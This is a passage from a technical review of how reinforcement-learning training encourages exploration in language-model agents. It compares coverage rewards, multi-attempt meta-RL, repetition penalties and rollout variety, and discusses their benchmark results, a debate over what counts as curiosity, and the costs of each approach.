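The program that lists the checkpoints also filters them for relevance. In ALFWorld, it lists only objects that matter for tasks, so the coverage reward already contains some knowledge of what the agent will need. Exploration and the task overlap most in TextCraft, where the checkpoints include carrying out valid crafting recipes. Coverage rewards alone raised Qwen3-4B's success there from 34.1% to 70.3%, probably because exploring was close to practising the task.

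Higher coverage also doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. Ye and colleagues tested whether summaries from different models helped another agent. GPT-4.1's summaries raised that agent's success by 4.3 points in TextCraft but lowered it by 0.2 points in ScienceWorld, although GPT-4.1 had covered more of ScienceWorld than any of the small models. Among the five small models, those with higher coverage tended to write less helpful summaries. In ALFWorld, summaries written after only ten steps of exploration lowered success for both the task-only and the interleaved agents.

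The measure counts only successful actions, so an agent gets no credit for what it learns from a failed one. In the bedroom, the interleaved agent tried to pick up a second object, failed, and learned that it could carry only one. Knowing that rule may help more in a later task than knowing what is in another drawer.

Few simulators list everything worth finding, but software can supply a similar signal automatically. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) count a step in a web application as new if it runs code that no earlier step has run. They had a general-purpose model explore 86 applications and kept each stretch of exploration up to its last new step. They then trained a smaller agent to imitate the resulting 24,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

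On ten unfamiliar applications, the agent ran new code in 20.7 of 50 steps on average, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two other open agents. The agents had different base models and memory systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The measure also counts opening an obscure settings menu as much as finding the checkout page, and Tian and colleagues did not test whether the exploration helped with any task.

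### Letting a failed attempt pay off later

When training rewards success over several attempts, designers don't have to list what is worth discovering. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a method called LaMer to train an agent with up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, then restarts from the same position. The next prompt contains the earlier transcripts and reflections, which are the agent's only memory of earlier attempts, since its weights don't change between them.

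An action at turn $t$ of attempt $n$ gets the return

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward from a later attempt, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.6 in the main experiments. Training also credits each reflection with the reward from the next attempt.

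For example, suppose an agent has two attempts to fetch a mug, each with a step limit, and training samples four such trials. In one trial, it succeeds immediately. In another, it finds the mug in the last drawer just as it runs out of steps, then goes straight there on its second attempt. In the other two, both attempts fail. The table compares the credit that the actions in each first attempt would get under GRPO, with no discounting within an attempt.

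| First attempt | Second attempt | Advantage, first attempt alone | Advantage, both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Not needed | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Fails but finds the mug | Succeeds | −0.58 | +0.47 |
| Fails | Fails | −0.58 | −0.94 |
| Fails | Fails | −0.58 | −0.94 |

Training penalizes the informative failure when only the first attempt counts. When both attempts count, the failure's return is 0.6, above the average of 0.4, so training makes the search more likely.

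Whether this is enough to change the agent's strategy depends on the discount. Suppose checking the likeliest places succeeds 30% of the time at first and 35% on a second attempt. Searching every drawer succeeds only 10% of the time at first, but 80% on a second attempt. The expected returns are

$$0.30+0.70\,\gamma\,(0.35)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10+0.90\,\gamma\,(0.80)$$

With $\gamma=0.6$, these are about 0.45 and 0.53, so the thorough search is better. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.42, checking the most likely places is better.

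As within a single attempt, the search earns this credit only if the agent uses what it found.

### Results from training over several attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and WebShop. The baseline in the table is GiGPO, the strongest of four methods that train on single attempts. "With notes" means the GiGPO agent could also see its earlier transcripts and reflections when tested.

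| Tasks solved | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, one attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| LaMer, one attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| GiGPO, three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO with notes, three attempts | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Over three attempts, LaMer led by 8 to 15 points even when the other agent had the same kind of notes. But it did worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and WebShop, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early success to gather information. With Llama-3.1-8B, though, LaMer raised first-attempt success in MineSweeper from 39.1% to 47.7%, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

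These results are only indirect evidence of better information seeking. The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so the gain there must come from learning from mistakes rather than uncovering hidden facts. Jiang and colleagues measured exploration by how varied the agent's trajectories were, and found more variety than after single-attempt training. They did not measure how much the agent learned from each failure.

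The form of the notes also affected performance. In MineSweeper, the success rate was 80.5% with reflections alone, 69.5% with transcripts alone and 74.4% with both. In Sokoban, the success rate with transcripts alone was 34.8%, lower than GiGPO achieved without notes. The reflections were apparently easier to use because they were shorter.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the skill of learning across attempts carries over to new games. The researchers rewarded the number of successes across three attempts and kept the full transcript in context. They trained Qwen3-14B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The trained model matched GPT-5.2, a stronger model at the time, and clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B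 had not practised either test game, so it could not simply have memorised good moves for them.

Other versions do not penalize early failures. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents to adapt to opponents, uses only the reward from the final attempt. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option to ignore rewards from attempts set aside for exploration. Both give the agent more freedom to experiment but remove its incentive to succeed early when it can.

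### Novelty within an attempt

A novelty reward can compare an observation with what the agent has already seen in the same attempt. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty instead of a bonus, subtracting 1/40 of the reward for success for each step that returns an observation already seen in the attempt. In ALFWorld, every failed action gets the reply "Nothing happens", so the agent loses reward for any failed action after the first.

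They chose a penalty because rewarding novelty directly could lead the agent to wander through parts of the environment unrelated to its task. With the penalty, the agent gets no reward just for observing something new.

To isolate the effect, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO, one with the penalty and one without, for 100 steps in ALFWorld.

| In unfamiliar rooms | No penalty | Penalty |
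|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Information-gathering actions that reveal something new | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Different places visited | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Attempts in which the agent finds the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The first two rows largely measure what the penalty already rewards. The last row is stronger evidence, because the agent gets no separate reward for finding the object. The trained agent itself seeks information better, although the test covers only one training run of each version.

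The evidence from WebShop is weaker. Dupty and colleagues report 78.3% success for their agent after full training, compared with a published 65.0% for GiGPO. But 40.8% of their agent's steps were repetitive, compared with 43.3% for the version of GiGPO they retrained, so less repetition probably explains little of the gain.

Comparing exact text works in ALFWorld because the same situation always produces the same words. On a web page with a clock or changing adverts, every refresh would count as new. Tian and colleagues' code-based measure should mostly avoid this problem, since a new advert usually runs the same code. A penalty for repetition can also discourage sensible checks, such as confirming that a drawer is still empty.

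*3SPO* (2026) rewards new states, but it limits wandering by shifting weight from novelty to progress towards the goal as visits accumulate.

### Variety between rollouts

Other methods reward or encourage differences between rollouts, like the bonus for retrieving new pages in Zhai and colleagues' interrupted run.

Tuyls and colleagues calculate their bonus from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it produces as it writes. If $\bar h_i$ is the average hidden state for response $i$, the bonus is

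$$b_i=\bar h_i^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j \bar h_j\bar h_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\bar h_i$$

where the sum covers all responses in the group and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose two responses have the representation (1, 0) and a third has (0, 1). With $\lambda$ close to zero, the first two get a bonus of about 0.5 each and the third gets about 1.

This increases exploration during training, but its gains in mathematics are not evidence that the model seeks information better. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to select among existing responses, it stopped helping when the responses were sampled at high temperature, probably because incoherent answers can also have unusual representations and so looked novel.

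*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) changes how the agent samples rollouts but not its reward. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy. During training, it samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so rollouts differ in what the agent is trying to do. The agent is also shown some earlier strategies and asked for a different one. In one phone task, the agent tapped slightly different points on the same text under ordinary sampling, while varied strategies led it to try the drop-down menu it needed.

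With Qwen3-4B, success on unseen coding tasks rose from 22.0% under ordinary GRPO to 29.2%. On unseen household tasks, where the model had to find and move objects, success rose from 46.0% to 60.8%. The GRPO agents also wrote strategies, so the gain came from the extra variety during training. The agents may have learned to search the house better, but Szot and colleagues measured only success. The method also needs a capable starting model, and it barely helped one with 0.6 billion parameters.

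### Whether sampling counts as curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argued in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026) that most of these methods shouldn't be called "curiosity". In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond and improves those predictions during the attempt. It chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them, and what it learns persists beyond its context window. In open-ended work, it must also choose what to investigate.

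A higher sampling temperature makes the medical assistant's questions more varied, but it doesn't help the assistant pick the question that best separates two diagnoses. Amayuelas and colleagues are especially critical of novelty signals computed from a model's own output, because these signals measure the output's variety rather than what the agent has learned about its environment. The same objection applies to the hidden-state bonus. Coverage rewards and repetition penalties do depend on the environment's responses, but they don't require the agent to predict those responses.

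The best counterargument is that a model with fixed weights can still learn within its context. Each reply changes its next prediction, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet their first two conditions. They object that nothing makes the agent choose actions for the information they provide, and that the learning is lost when the context runs out. Training over several attempts partly addresses the first objection, because it rewards early actions that make later success more likely.

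A system with fixed weights can also be excellent at seeking information, as the latest systems' results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In a partially observable task, the best policy is a fixed rule that maps everything seen so far to the next action. Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by how a system works, so exploring well would not be enough for a system to count as curious. Whether the agent finds useful information matters more for the question of decoupling.

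Their proposed tests are useful under either definition. One gives the agent two actions of similar value for the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. Another clears the agent's context, keeps its stored notes and checks whether its predictions are still accurate. LaMer's strong results with reflections alone suggest that an agent can keep useful knowledge without the transcripts, but Jiang and colleagues measured success rather than the accuracy of predictions.

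### Costs and risks

| Training method | Extra cost | What the training code needs | Risk of needless exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage reward, with exploration before each task | Exploration rollouts, then extra steps in use | A list of discoveries or a record of the code run | High, because the agent explores before it knows the task |
| Success over several attempts | About twice the training time for LaMer, and longer prompts | A way to detect failure and restart | Moderate, because exploration must pay off in a later attempt |
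| Penalty for repeated observations | Very little | A reliable way to recognise repeats | Low, though irrelevant new observations avoid the penalty |
| Variety between rollouts | Hidden-state calculations, or a written strategy before every action | The final reward | Mostly limited to training |

Exploring first can take many more steps than a short task itself. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the agent cooled a mug and put it on the coffee machine in seven steps, while its exploration of the bedroom took 49. The extra steps are easier to justify if many tasks share one environment. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are often too large to explore fully in advance and suggest exploration guided by the task as a next step.

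Training over several attempts suits games and software that can restart safely. It suits medical treatment much less well, because a doctor can't undo the effects of a wrong drug before trying again. LaMer's first attempts were weaker in two of the three tasks, which would be a serious drawback in medicine.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the repetition penalty reached 94.0% success in ALFWorld, even though the penalty requires neither a list of checkpoints nor a second attempt. Ye and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% with interleaved training, under a different set-up. In ALFWorld, at least, an agent may get much of the benefit of exploration training just by learning not to repeat itself.
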